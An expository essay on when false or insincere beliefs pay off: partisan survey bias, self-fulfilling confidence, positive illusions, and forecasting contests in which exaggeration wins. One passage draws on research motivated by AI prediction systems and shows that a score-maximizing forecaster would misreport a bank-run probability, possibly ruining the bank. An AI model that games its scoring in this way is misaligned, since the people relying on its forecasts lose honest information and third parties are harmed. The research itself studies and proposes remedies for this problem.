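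### Skin cream and gun bans

If people misread evidence because they lack skill with numbers, people with more skill should disagree less along party lines. Kahan's account suggests that they might instead use their skill to defend their side. To test this, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to interpret an invented study. One version of the study described patients with a skin rash.

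| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but the large number in the top left corner makes the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers in a study of whether crime fell or rose in cities that banned concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer favoured the ban in some versions and went against it in others.

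Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. In the skin-cream versions, people who scored higher on a numeracy test did better, and their politics made no meaningful difference. In the gun-ban versions, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. The gap was 25 points among partisans with low numeracy. Kahan and colleagues propose that numerate people accept the quick answer when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) had reported a similar pattern among people who were good at resisting intuitive but wrong answers.

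The difference between the two gaps, 20 points, had a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been small. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure to replicate the effect, though a post from the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study, which was testing a way to reduce bias, was a convincing replication. In a large study, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson and colleagues (2021) also failed to reproduce the finding that numerate people are more biased. Lind and colleagues (2018) gave Swedes a version about immigration and crime, and found that numeracy reduced the bias. The claim that numeracy makes partisans more biased now looks doubtful. Identity-protective cognition could still be real, since people might favour their group's answer equally, whatever their numeracy.

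### Paying for correct answers

A 1988 national survey asked Americans whether unemployment had gone up or down since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The other strong Democrats may have been mistaken or unwilling to give a Republican president credit.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried to separate these possibilities by paying people to be right. In 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president, they asked Americans about unemployment, the federal debt, the price of petrol and similar facts, with a time limit to stop them from looking up the answers. They offered some participants $1 or $2 for each correct answer. The table gives the percentages of partisans' answers that were correct, wrong in their own party's favour, or wrong in the other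 direction. Bias is the difference between the two error percentages.

| | Wrong in own party's favour | Correct | Wrong in the other direction | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 39.6 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 11.5 |
| Paid | 34.8 | 36.5 | 28.7 | 6.1 |

Payment roughly halved the bias. In 2008 the researchers also tried replacing payment with a message telling people that it was "really important" to answer accurately. The message reduced the bias by 6.6 points, compared with 6.1 for money that year, though both estimates are imprecise. People who knew more about politics were more biased only when they had neither incentive. So at least some of the extra bias of well-informed partisans seems to depend on how hard they are trying to be right.

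Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found larger effects. On questions where the parties disagreed to begin with, incentives reduced partisan gaps by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another. The gaps shrank further when the researchers also paid people for answering "don't know". To see why, suppose a Democrat thinks two answers are equally likely, would get $1 for the right one, and values supporting her party at 5 cents. The partisan answer is worth 55 cents to her and the other 50, so she gives the partisan answer without believing it. If "don't know" pays 60 cents, she admits she doesn't know. A gap that survives payment for correct answers can therefore come from ignorance as well as from sincere false belief.

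Economists drew opposite conclusions from these results. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) took them as evidence that respondents don't believe what they say. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), welcomed them as evidence that weak incentives cause political irrationality. On his view, people can sincerely hold a false belief and think harder about it only once being wrong costs them money.

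The payments alone don't show whether someone who changes her answer for $2 knew the truth all along or worked it out on the spot, and Prior and colleagues allow for both. A theory based only on the price of errors doesn't easily explain why their free message worked about as well as money, since the message didn't make errors any more expensive. Loyalty alone doesn't easily explain the survey answers either, because no friends were watching. Perhaps people answer surveys using habits they learned around other people, and similar habits may have led the debaters to believe in their assigned sides.

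The choice between belief and profession may also be too simple. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* describes a theory from Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) on which people store beliefs in separate fragments, tied to particular contexts, and so can hold inconsistent beliefs at once. If so, a partisan might believe one thing during a political argument and another when someone offers her money. (Researchers face a related question about language models, which a later section takes up.)

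Khanna and Sood (2018) combined the two kinds of experiment by giving people numerical tasks like Kahan's and offering some of them money to report accurately what the data showed. They found that, without the incentive, some people gave the answer that suited their politics even though they had read the numbers correctly. But the incentive also made people more biased in judging the study's credibility. When the result was unwelcome, they reported it and then found reasons to doubt it.

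Behaviour outside surveys suggests that some partisan beliefs are sincere. Gerber and Huber found that after an election, consumption rose in areas with many supporters of the winner. People who spend more because they expect good times are risking their own money. But people can more easily disagree honestly about the future than about last year's unemployment rate, and a new government's policies might really benefit its supporters.

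Partisan bias also seems to be stronger near elections. Angelucci, Gutmann and a colleague showed Americans one true story and one fake one and asked them to pick the true one. Nieman Lab reports that people were 4% more likely to pick the true story if it favoured their party, and that figure rose to 11% in the days before the 2020 election. Loyalty may matter more then, but campaigns also change what people read and hear.

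### Different sources and different trust

Partisans may also disagree because they trust different sources, even if they all reason well and care only about the truth. Suppose two people each have a credence of 50% that a gun ban reduces crime, and then read in a newspaper that it does. One thinks the newspaper is right 90% of the time on such questions, so her credence rises to 90%. The other thinks it is right only 40% of the time, so hers falls to 40%. After three such reports, if both revise their credences correctly and treat the newspaper's errors as independent, the first is almost certain that the ban works and the second is at 23%.

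This could also explain part of the gun-ban experiment. Someone with good reason to think that bans reduce crime should be surprised by a table that seems to show the opposite, so she has more reason to check her reading than someone who expected that result. This difference in checking could produce Kahan's pattern even if neither person cared what her friends think. Letting an earlier opinion about guns decide the final answer would still be a mistake, because the question was only about what the data showed. A better test would change what participants think their group believes without changing their other evidence.

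Differences in trust can explain the gaps that remain when people are trying their best, but not why a small payment or a polite request would make the gaps smaller. Trust may also depend on loyalty, because people often learn from their group which newspapers to believe.

### The cost to everyone else

The voter at the start of this section loses a tenth of a cent by being wrong. If the better policy is worth $10,000 to each of 100 million citizens, her wrong vote costs the country $100,000 on average, and she casts it to avoid losing $300 herself. Caplan notes that indulging in irrationality can be efficient, but usually isn't when other people bear the losses, as they do in elections. Kahan and colleagues call the result a "tragedy of the science communications commons". Everyone would benefit if citizens agreed on the facts, but no individual can bring that about by changing her own mind.

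The damage is smaller if people only profess the false belief, because a secret ballot lets them vote according to what they really think. But their pretence makes dissent look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members privately doubt its doctrine, but all 100 endorse it in public. Each doubter thinks she would be alone if she spoke up, although most of the group agrees with her.

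## Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Some beliefs affect the facts they are about. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, an essay in his 1897 collection, the philosopher and psychologist William James imagines that he is stuck on a mountain in the Alps and can escape only by a dangerous leap. He has never made such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, his feet will be steady and he will probably get across, but if he is full of doubt, he will hesitate, jump weakly and fall. James thinks he would be wise to believe that he can make the leap, because the belief helps to make itself true.

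Good's theorem assumes that a belief affects the world only through the act it leads someone to choose. James's climber will jump whatever he believes, since staying put is hopeless, but his confidence changes how well he jumps.

### The leap in numbers

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a cleaner version in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed, so any credence he has is calibrated. If he is certain of success he gets across, and if he is certain of failure he falls, so either certainty has a perfect expected Brier score of zero. Accuracy gives him no reason to prefer one to the other, but he has an excellent practical reason to be certain of success, and that belief would be true.

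Misbelief enters when confidence helps but doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that a climber's chance of success is

0.2 + 0.7 × her credence that she will succeed.

Her credence c matches her chance of success, 0.2 + 0.7c, only when c = 2/3. If she is certain of success instead, her chance is 90%, so she is overconfident by ten percentage points but much more likely to survive. Her expected Brier score also improves, from 0.22 to 0.10.

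A proper scoring rule normally prevents this, because a forecaster can change only the penalty for miscalibration, which is (c − q)² for a credence *c* and a true chance *q*. The climber can also change the other part of her expected Brier score, q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is. Becoming certain raises the miscalibration penalty from 0 to 0.01 but lowers q(1 − q) from 0.22 to 0.09.

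The score does not always favour confidence, though. On a harder leap, where her chance of success is 0.05 + 0.5 × her credence, it favours a very low credence.

| | Credence | Chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier leap | 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| | 2/3 | 67% | 0.22 |
| | 1 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Harder leap | 0 | 5% | 0.05 |
| | 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 |
| | 1 | 55% | 0.45 |

On the harder leap, the calibrated credence is 0.1, but a credence of 0 gets the best score and a credence of 1 gives her the best chance of surviving. On the easier leap, the same credence had the best payoff and the best score only because certainty happened to make success very predictable.

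Steady feet save the climber. If years of training steadied her just as much, she could correctly believe she had a 90% chance and score 0.09, slightly better than the overconfident climber. The false belief is valuable to someone whose body responds to doubt and who has no other way to calm it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The same problem arises when a forecaster announces a probability and other people act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster cannot influence the event, and that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when the forecaster can influence the event. They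 were interested in proposals for AI systems that only make predictions, which some researchers hope would be safer than systems that pursue goals.

They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once she has announced it. In their example, a newspaper announces a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and the true chance becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

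The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, so announcing any of them would be honest. Announcing 10% and announcing 90% both give an expected Brier score of 0.09, although the bank's customers would strongly prefer the first. The newspaper can get a better score by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and lowers the expected score to 0.054, the best available. A forecaster who cared only about her score would exaggerate the chance of a run and probably ruin the bank.

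Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some situations, even when there is only one fixed point. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the edge of the scale. The Brier formula shows why. Starting from an honest forecast, a small lie adds almost nothing to the penalty for miscalibration, because that penalty is the square of a small number. But the lie also makes the event more or less predictable, in proportion to the size of the lie. So unless the event is exactly 50% likely, or the forecast has no influence at that point, a small enough lie in the right direction improves the score.

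The more influence a forecaster has, the larger the lie that can improve her score. With the Brier score and two possible outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most half the rate at which the forecast moves the true chance. If every ten points she announces move the chance by two, her best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to ten points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the gap averaged 0.10 by a standard measure of distance. These models were simple, with the true chance changing linearly with the forecast, so they show that sizeable errors are possible but not how common they are in practice.

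With two outcomes, a rule can make the gap as small as one likes, but only by weighting some errors far more heavily than others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this for every pattern of influence of a given strength. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

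Another remedy is to stop the forecaster from taking her own influence into account. She treats the chance produced by her last forecast as fixed, makes it her next forecast, and repeats. On the easier leap, someone who starts at 0 would move to 20%, 34%, then 44%, and eventually settle at 67%. This procedure leads to an honest forecast, which newspaper readers need, though the climber would be safer with the exaggerated one.

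### Positive illusions

Confidence might also help people in ordinary life by keeping them cheerful and persistent. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, challenged the common view that mentally healthy people see themselves accurately. They reviewed evidence that most people rate themselves too highly, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. For instance, people think they have more control over dice when they throw the dice themselves. Taylor and Brown argued that these illusions help people be happy, care about others and work productively, especially after bad news.

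Some of the evidence that these beliefs are false is weaker than it looks. Taylor and Brown write that most people cannot be better than the average person, but this depends on what "average" means. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the mean is one accident, and nine of the ten are better than that. They also cite a study in which students rated their own warmth and friendliness more highly than observers did. That comparison doesn't depend on averages, but it assumes that the observers were right.

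Even if the beliefs are false, they may not make people happy. Happiness could instead lead people to think well of themselves, and someone who flatters herself on one questionnaire may also exaggerate her mental health on the next. Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, challenged the logic and evidence of the original argument. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, replied that their critics had concentrated on three pages that showed only how common the illusions were, not whether they were beneficial. Taylor and colleagues (2003) later used several measures of mental health and several judges, and found that people who thought too well of themselves tended to be mentally healthier. Using several measures and judges helps with the problem of exaggerated questionnaire answers, but the finding doesn't show whether the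 inflated self-image or the better mental health came first.

Another part of the case was depressive realism, the idea that depressed people judge themselves more accurately. In a 1979 experiment, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button, then asked how much control they had over whether a light came on. When the students had no control, those who were not depressed sometimes thought they had a lot, while depressed students were closer to the truth. But a person who always gives low estimates will look accurate whenever the true figure is zero, and might be less accurate than others if it were 50%.

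In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated this kind of experiment with newer measures. They found no association between depressive symptoms and how people judged their control, according to *Sadder but Wiser?* (2022), a blog post about the work. Moore told HealthDay (2022) that the results had undermined his belief in depressive realism. Seeing clearly no longer appears to come with depression, though illusions could still be good for people even if depressed people have just as many of them.

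Before this replication, McKay and Dennett had chosen positive illusions as their only example of adaptive misbelief. Among their commentators, Wilson and Lynn (2010) thought that useful misbeliefs were common but that positive illusions were a weak example, and Millikan (2010) questioned whether they met McKay and Dennett's criteria at all. McKay and Dennett answered in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009) that some critics were too attached to the assumption that misbelief is harmful. Positive illusions still seem a plausible candidate, but nobody has convincingly shown that the falsehood itself is beneficial.

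Baumeister (1989) suggested that there is an "optimal margin of illusion", in which people see things as slightly better than they are. He argued that they would get most of the emotional benefit without the danger of acting on a badly mistaken picture. He relied partly on research linking accuracy with depression, which now looks doubtful, but economists have a different argument for the same conclusion.

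### The pleasure of looking forward

Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) starts from the fact that people enjoy expecting good things. Someone who thinks she will be rich next year is happier now, but she makes worse decisions because she acts on the same belief. In their model, a person holds whichever beliefs give her the highest average well-being over her life, counting both anticipation and what actually happens.

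Suppose a woman can stake any share of her savings on an even-money bet that she has a 60% chance of winning. She enjoys anticipating the result in one period and experiences it in the next, and the two periods count equally. Her well-being is 1,000 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of her final savings to her starting savings, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. She stakes whatever share looks best to her.

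| Credence in winning | Share staked | Expected well-being, by her credence | Expected well-being, by the true odds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 65% | 30% | 46 | 15 | 30 |
| 82% | 64% | 222 | −112 | 55 |
| 90% | 80% | 368 | −291 | 38 |

Raising the credence from 60% to 65% improves anticipation by 26 and worsens the result by only 5. The false belief does little harm at first because small changes in the stake hardly matter near the best stake, just as a small error in output hardly reduced firm A's profit in the duopoly. The harm then grows quickly, and average well-being is highest at a credence of about 82%. By the true odds, a woman with that credence would be better off not betting at all, but her enjoyment of looking forward more than makes up for this.

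Brunnermeier and Parker reach a similar result for investors in general, who should either take larger risks than an accurate investor would or bet in the opposite direction. In one of their examples, a share has a 75% chance of doing well and investors differ only in their beliefs. The market settles with 78% of investors believing the chance is 82% and buying, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against them. Nobody has the accurate belief, and people gamble against each other although they could all avoid the risk.

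In most of the earlier cases, a false belief helped because it changed what someone did or how others responded. Here the changed action only does harm. As Brunnermeier and Parker note, someone with accurate beliefs already acts in the way that maximises well-being, so the only benefit comes from the pleasant feeling. The woman would do best if she could dream about winning while staking only 20%, but the model assumes that she uses the same beliefs to anticipate the result and to choose her stake. It also assumes that anticipation matters as much as the result. If she has to live with the result for much longer, the best credence moves back towards 60%.

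Optimism can also make its own prediction less likely to come true, the reverse of what happened to the climber. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes an agent whose chance of reaching a target depends on luck and on effort he would rather avoid. If nothing restrains his optimism, he believes luck alone will get him there, makes no effort, and on average ends up worse off than he expected. Brunnermeier and Parker expect people to restrain their optimism when a great deal is at stake, and they mention that weather forecasters and bookmakers, who have to be right, make very accurate predictions.

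### Can a benefit be a reason to believe?

The climber gains from being certain, but that gain may not be a reason to be certain. The mathematician William Clifford made the classic case against treating it as one in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner suspects that his old ship is unsafe. Repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself into trusting the ship. It sinks with everyone on board, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford concludes that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

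James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people may sometimes believe what they hope is true, provided that the choice is important, they can't avoid making it, and the evidence can't settle it. He also argued that "faith in a fact can help create the fact". Bob's confidence helps him get across, whereas the shipowner's did nothing for the ship. Clifford need not object to Bob, because once Bob is certain that he will get across, and knows how his confidence affects his chances, his evidence supports his certainty. The overconfident climber is harder for Clifford to excuse, because her evidence supports at most 90% confidence.

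The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003) that evidence gives people reasons to believe things whatever their goals are. For example, someone who would rather not know how a film ends still has good reason to believe a friend who tells her, even though the belief serves none of her goals and spoils the film. If he is right, the reasons that evidence provides don't depend on whether the belief is useful. This doesn't rule out usefulness as a separate reason to believe something.

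Many philosophers think the benefits of holding a belief are not reasons to hold it, because people cannot respond to them directly. If a billionaire offers someone a fortune to believe that the moon is made of cheese, she can't simply start believing it. On this view, the money is a reason to visit a hypnotist, but not a reason for the belief. Susanna Rinard's *No Exception for Belief* (2017) disagrees, arguing that the same standards apply to beliefs as to actions. Deciding what to believe is then a case of deciding what to do, and evidence matters because ignoring it usually turns out badly. Kelly's film example is awkward for Rinard, because ignoring the evidence there would turn out well. She could reply that someone able to ignore such good testimony would probably also do so when it would turn out badly.

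Greaves has a case in which following the evidence conflicts with accuracy as well as with profit. Emily can plainly see a child in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the first child is not there, they will all come out. In the first case, the best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 about each of the ten, for a total expected Brier score of 2.5. In the second, she scores 1 for her mistake about the first child and 0 for everything else. Denying what she sees makes her beliefs more accurate overall, yet it seems plainly irrational. Epistemic rationality doesn't seem to allow people to believe a known falsehood about one thing in order to be more accurate about others.

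### Choosing the right falsehood

Even if Rinard is right, people may not be able to use such reasons well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, objects in *Doublethink* (2007) that nobody can judge whether a false belief would be useful without first finding out the truth, and by then it is too late to believe it. Someone who doesn't find out the truth is only guessing that ignorance will be good for her.

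Suppose the climber could instead wait for a rescue team, with an 80% chance of survival. On the easier leap she should make herself certain and jump, which gives her a 90% chance. On the harder one she should wait, since even certainty gives her only 55%. To choose correctly, she has to know how her confidence affects her chances. But if she knows that, she also knows that certainty on the easier leap would overstate her chance. She might lower her credence to 90%, which reduces her chance to 83%. If she notices this, her credence drops to 83% and her chance to 78%, and if she keeps reasoning this way she ends up back at 2/3. She should then wait for the rescue team, which gives her an 80% chance, while a climber who stays certain without examining her belief would jump with a 90% chance.

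Brunnermeier and Parker avoid the objection by supposing that an unconscious process chooses the beliefs, so people never realise they are biased. But the best belief in their model depends on the true odds, so something in the person has to respond to those odds. Evolution or habit could do this roughly, by preserving whatever degree of optimism had worked well. The bias would then fit past conditions, and an optimist whose ancestors mostly faced easier leaps would jump when she should wait.

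The writer Julia Galef argues that overconfidence helps only by offsetting other faults, such as too much fear of failure. Someone without that fear can see that a venture is worth trying despite poor odds. In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Galef cites Elon Musk, who thought SpaceX had about a 10% chance of success, and Jeff Bezos, who gave Amazon about 30%. Both went ahead because success would be worth so much. They are famous because they succeeded, so their cases show that accurate founders can be bold, but not that accurate founders do better on average than overconfident ones.

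Galef's argument fits the climber, whose fault is that doubt makes her stumble, and the animal that couldn't lower its threshold for running. But it doesn't fit the deluded firm in the duopoly, which gained because its rival gave way, or the woman with the bet, who gained because she enjoyed looking forward to winning, which is hardly a fault.

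## Forecasting contests that the most accurate forecaster loses

Contestants in a forecasting tournament state probabilities for a list of events, and the organisers score them with a proper scoring rule. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows that the best forecaster can be almost certain to lose, even though nobody's forecast affects what happens.

### Three hundred contestants

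In the tournaments Aldous studies, a contestant's score is the sum of her Brier scores on all the questions, and the lowest total wins. As before, her expected score is the irreducible randomness of the events, which is the same for everyone, plus her squared errors, so a more accurate forecaster has a lower total on average.

Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, from 0 for the most accurate contestant to 0.3 for the least accurate, and whether a forecast was too high or too low was random on each question. In two-person contests, a perfect forecaster beat someone with an error of 0.1 about 87% of the time, and someone with an error of 0.2 about 99% of the time. But in the full field, the most accurate contestant never won, and the most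 likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy.

To see why, take a simpler case in which every true probability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time and always scores exactly 25 over the 100 questions. A rival who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random scores 0.16 on a question if her forecast is on the correct side of 0.5 and 0.36 if it isn't. Her expected total is 26, with a standard deviation of about 1 (Aldous gives 0.98). To beat the perfect forecaster, she has to be on the correct side on at least 56 questions, and Aldous puts her chance of winning at around 15%.

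If there are 30 such rivals and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster is 1 − 0.85³⁰, or about 99%.

In a field of 300 contestants, the luckiest will typically lean toward the correct outcome about 64 times. How much this helps her depends on the size of her error.

| Error | Average score | Score with 64 lucky leans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
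| 0.05 | 25.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.14 | 27.0 | 23.0 |
| 0.28 | 32.8 | 25.0 |

The winner is likely to be someone whose error is neither tiny nor very large. Someone with a tiny error gains little from luck because her forecasts barely differ from the true probabilities, while someone with a very large error loses too much on the questions she gets wrong. Aldous expects a winning score of about 23, and would not be surprised if it belonged to the 100th or 200th best forecaster. The few best contestants make almost identical forecasts and get almost identical scores, so together they have little more chance of winning than one of them would alone.

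Longer contests improve the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning, but slowly. With 400 questions, a rival with an error of 0.1 has about a 2% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, but if there are 300 such rivals, at least one almost certainly will. Reducing that chance to 20% takes about 1,000 questions.

### How realistic the paradox is

The effect weakens when nobody is very accurate. Aldous raised the range of errors in steps, to 0.05–0.35, 0.1–0.4 and 0.15–0.45. The best contestants soon became the most likely to win, because their forecasts now differed enough for some of them to be lucky too. The winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might expect.

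His most serious caveat is that the model treats contestants' errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the 30 rivals in the simple case always made identical forecasts, they would beat the perfect forecaster only 15% of the time, because either all of them would get lucky or none would.

Some evidence also suggests that real tournaments identify skill. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". Aldous quotes its researchers as reporting that this group stayed highly accurate for two more years, whereas people who had only been lucky would have fallen back toward the average. Picking the top few per cent is also easier than picking the single best forecaster, although Aldous found a similar effect among his simulated top ten.

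McKay and Dennett would rule out a single lucky win as a case of useful misbelief, because the benefit has to be systematic. In a forecasting contest, part of the benefit is systematic. Against 30 rivals with an error of 0.1, a perfect forecaster has about a 1% chance of coming first. If she added random errors of the same size to her own forecasts, she would be one of 31 equal contestants and her chance would rise to about 3%, although her expected score would get worse. But she could submit the altered forecasts without believing them.

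### Exaggerating to win

Aldous's contestants all report what they believe, so his paradox is purely a result of luck. Contestants who care only about first place can improve their chances by reporting something other than what they believe. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. They found that such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than those she believes.

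*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Misreporting worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.16 to about 0.18.

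Honest forecasting can even make winning impossible. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5, for which Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice, by far the best forecaster, always loses. She could raise her chance of winning to 50% by forecasting 0 or 1.

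Contestants do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. His method depended on good estimates of the true probabilities, so accurate beliefs were still useful to him even though the organisers didn't see them. A sincerely overconfident contestant might submit similar numbers and gain the same advantage, but she would not know when exaggeration would hurt her chances.

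It is a bad idea for someone who is already winning. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), MacKay recalls leading his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games to go. To protect his lead over the head of department, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department had been copying all along. MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance so that nobody can adjust to the standings, which would have stopped him but wouldn't stop Alice or Landgraf.

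### When honesty is nearly the best policy

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that these incentives can persist in a long contest, although many people had assumed they would fade. In their counterexample, every event is the toss of a biased coin. One forecaster knows which way each coin is biased, and the others know nothing and say 50%.

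Suppose each coin has a 90% chance of landing on its favoured side. If the informed forecaster honestly says 90%, she beats the others unless more than 30% of the tosses go against her. If she hedges and says 70%, her expected score is worse, but she wins unless more than 40% go against her. She should therefore hedge, and Monroe and colleagues show that a similar result holds for any number of coins. But the benefit is very small. With 32 coins, hedging reduces her chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000, so a real contestant might not bother to hedge.

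They also find that two contestants will be nearly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and about the events, and thinks her own chance of winning is between roughly 20% and 80%. A small improvement in her score then adds about the same amount to her chance of winning wherever it comes from. To maximise her chance of winning, she should therefore more or less maximise her expected score, which under a proper scoring rule she does by forecasting honestly.

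More questions make the guarantee of honesty stronger, as long as these conditions still hold. But if one contestant is even slightly better, a long enough contest puts her far ahead and the conditions fail. In the version published in 2025, Monroe and colleagues add that the result probably doesn't extend to a large group of good forecasters. Each has to beat the top scorer among the others, who will probably have been lucky, so each again has a reason to exaggerate. They suggest that organisers reveal less on leaderboards during a contest, so contestants don't know when they are far ahead or behind.

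### Contests that reward honesty

The simplest remedy is to pay everyone in proportion to her score, but organisers like a single large prize because it attracts attention and is easy to administer. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the winner depends only on the forecasts and the yes-or-no outcomes, no rule can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They therefore use a lottery. With *n* contestants, each one's chance of winning is

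1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where a score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In their example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 0.95.

But the lottery barely favours skill. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues' second design holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, this eventually picks out the best forecaster, but it can take a very large number of events. Suppose an organiser with 100 contestants wants to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. By the bounds in Frongillo and colleagues, about 1,500 events are enough in an ordinary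 contest if everyone is honest, while the guarantee for the lotteries needs about 440,000. Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise that also chooses the winner partly at random. Contestants may report forecasts that differ slightly from their beliefs, but the number of events needed grows with the number of contestants no faster than in an honest ordinary contest.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no important competition that has used either method, and think the reliance on chance is one reason. They attribute the problem to randomness in the outcomes. An event with a 5% probability sometimes happens, and a forecaster who sensibly said 6% then gets a terrible score. They prove that if organisers could score people against the true probabilities, honesty would be an equilibrium without a lottery, under fairly broad assumptions. Organisers don't know the true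 probabilities, so WOMAC (short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd") estimates them. For each contestant, it finds the other contestants whose forecasts best matched the outcomes, often the top 5% or so, and scores her by how close her forecasts were to their average.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past tournaments (1,683 forecasters on 50 questions, and 304 forecasters on 58 questions). WOMAC scores on some of the questions predicted people's accuracy on the remaining questions better than ordinary scores did, which is good evidence that the method reduces the effect of luck. The evidence that it encourages honesty is weaker. The proof covers scoring against the truth, not against an estimate, and the contestants didn't know about WOMAC.

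The method also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, so that averaging cancels them. If the leading forecasters all make the same mistake, WOMAC will penalise the one forecaster who avoids it. Shared errors therefore make this remedy less reliable, although they also make Aldous's paradox less of a problem.

### Choosing a model from a leaderboard

Machine-learning leaderboards rank models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks, and companies often use the rankings to decide which model to buy. If the models are scored on stated probabilities, Aldous's paradox applies directly. Most leaderboards instead count how many tasks a model completes. The best model is then more likely to come first than any other single model, but it may still usually lose. Suppose one model can solve 80% of all tasks of some kind, 20 others can each solve 79%, and a benchmark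 tests them on 500 tasks. If their results are independent, the best model comes first about 12% of the time.

The top-ranked model has probably been lucky, so its score is probably too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this "winner's curse" by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models again on each set. It then measures how far the leader's score on each set exceeds the same model's score on the whole benchmark, and adjusts for the number of tasks drawn.

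Xu and colleagues applied this to a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which tested 173 systems on 500 software-engineering tasks. The two joint leaders scored 79.2%, of which they estimate 0.9 percentage points came from luck. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Each leader came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the third-place system came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the top tier, a group the benchmark could not reliably separate.

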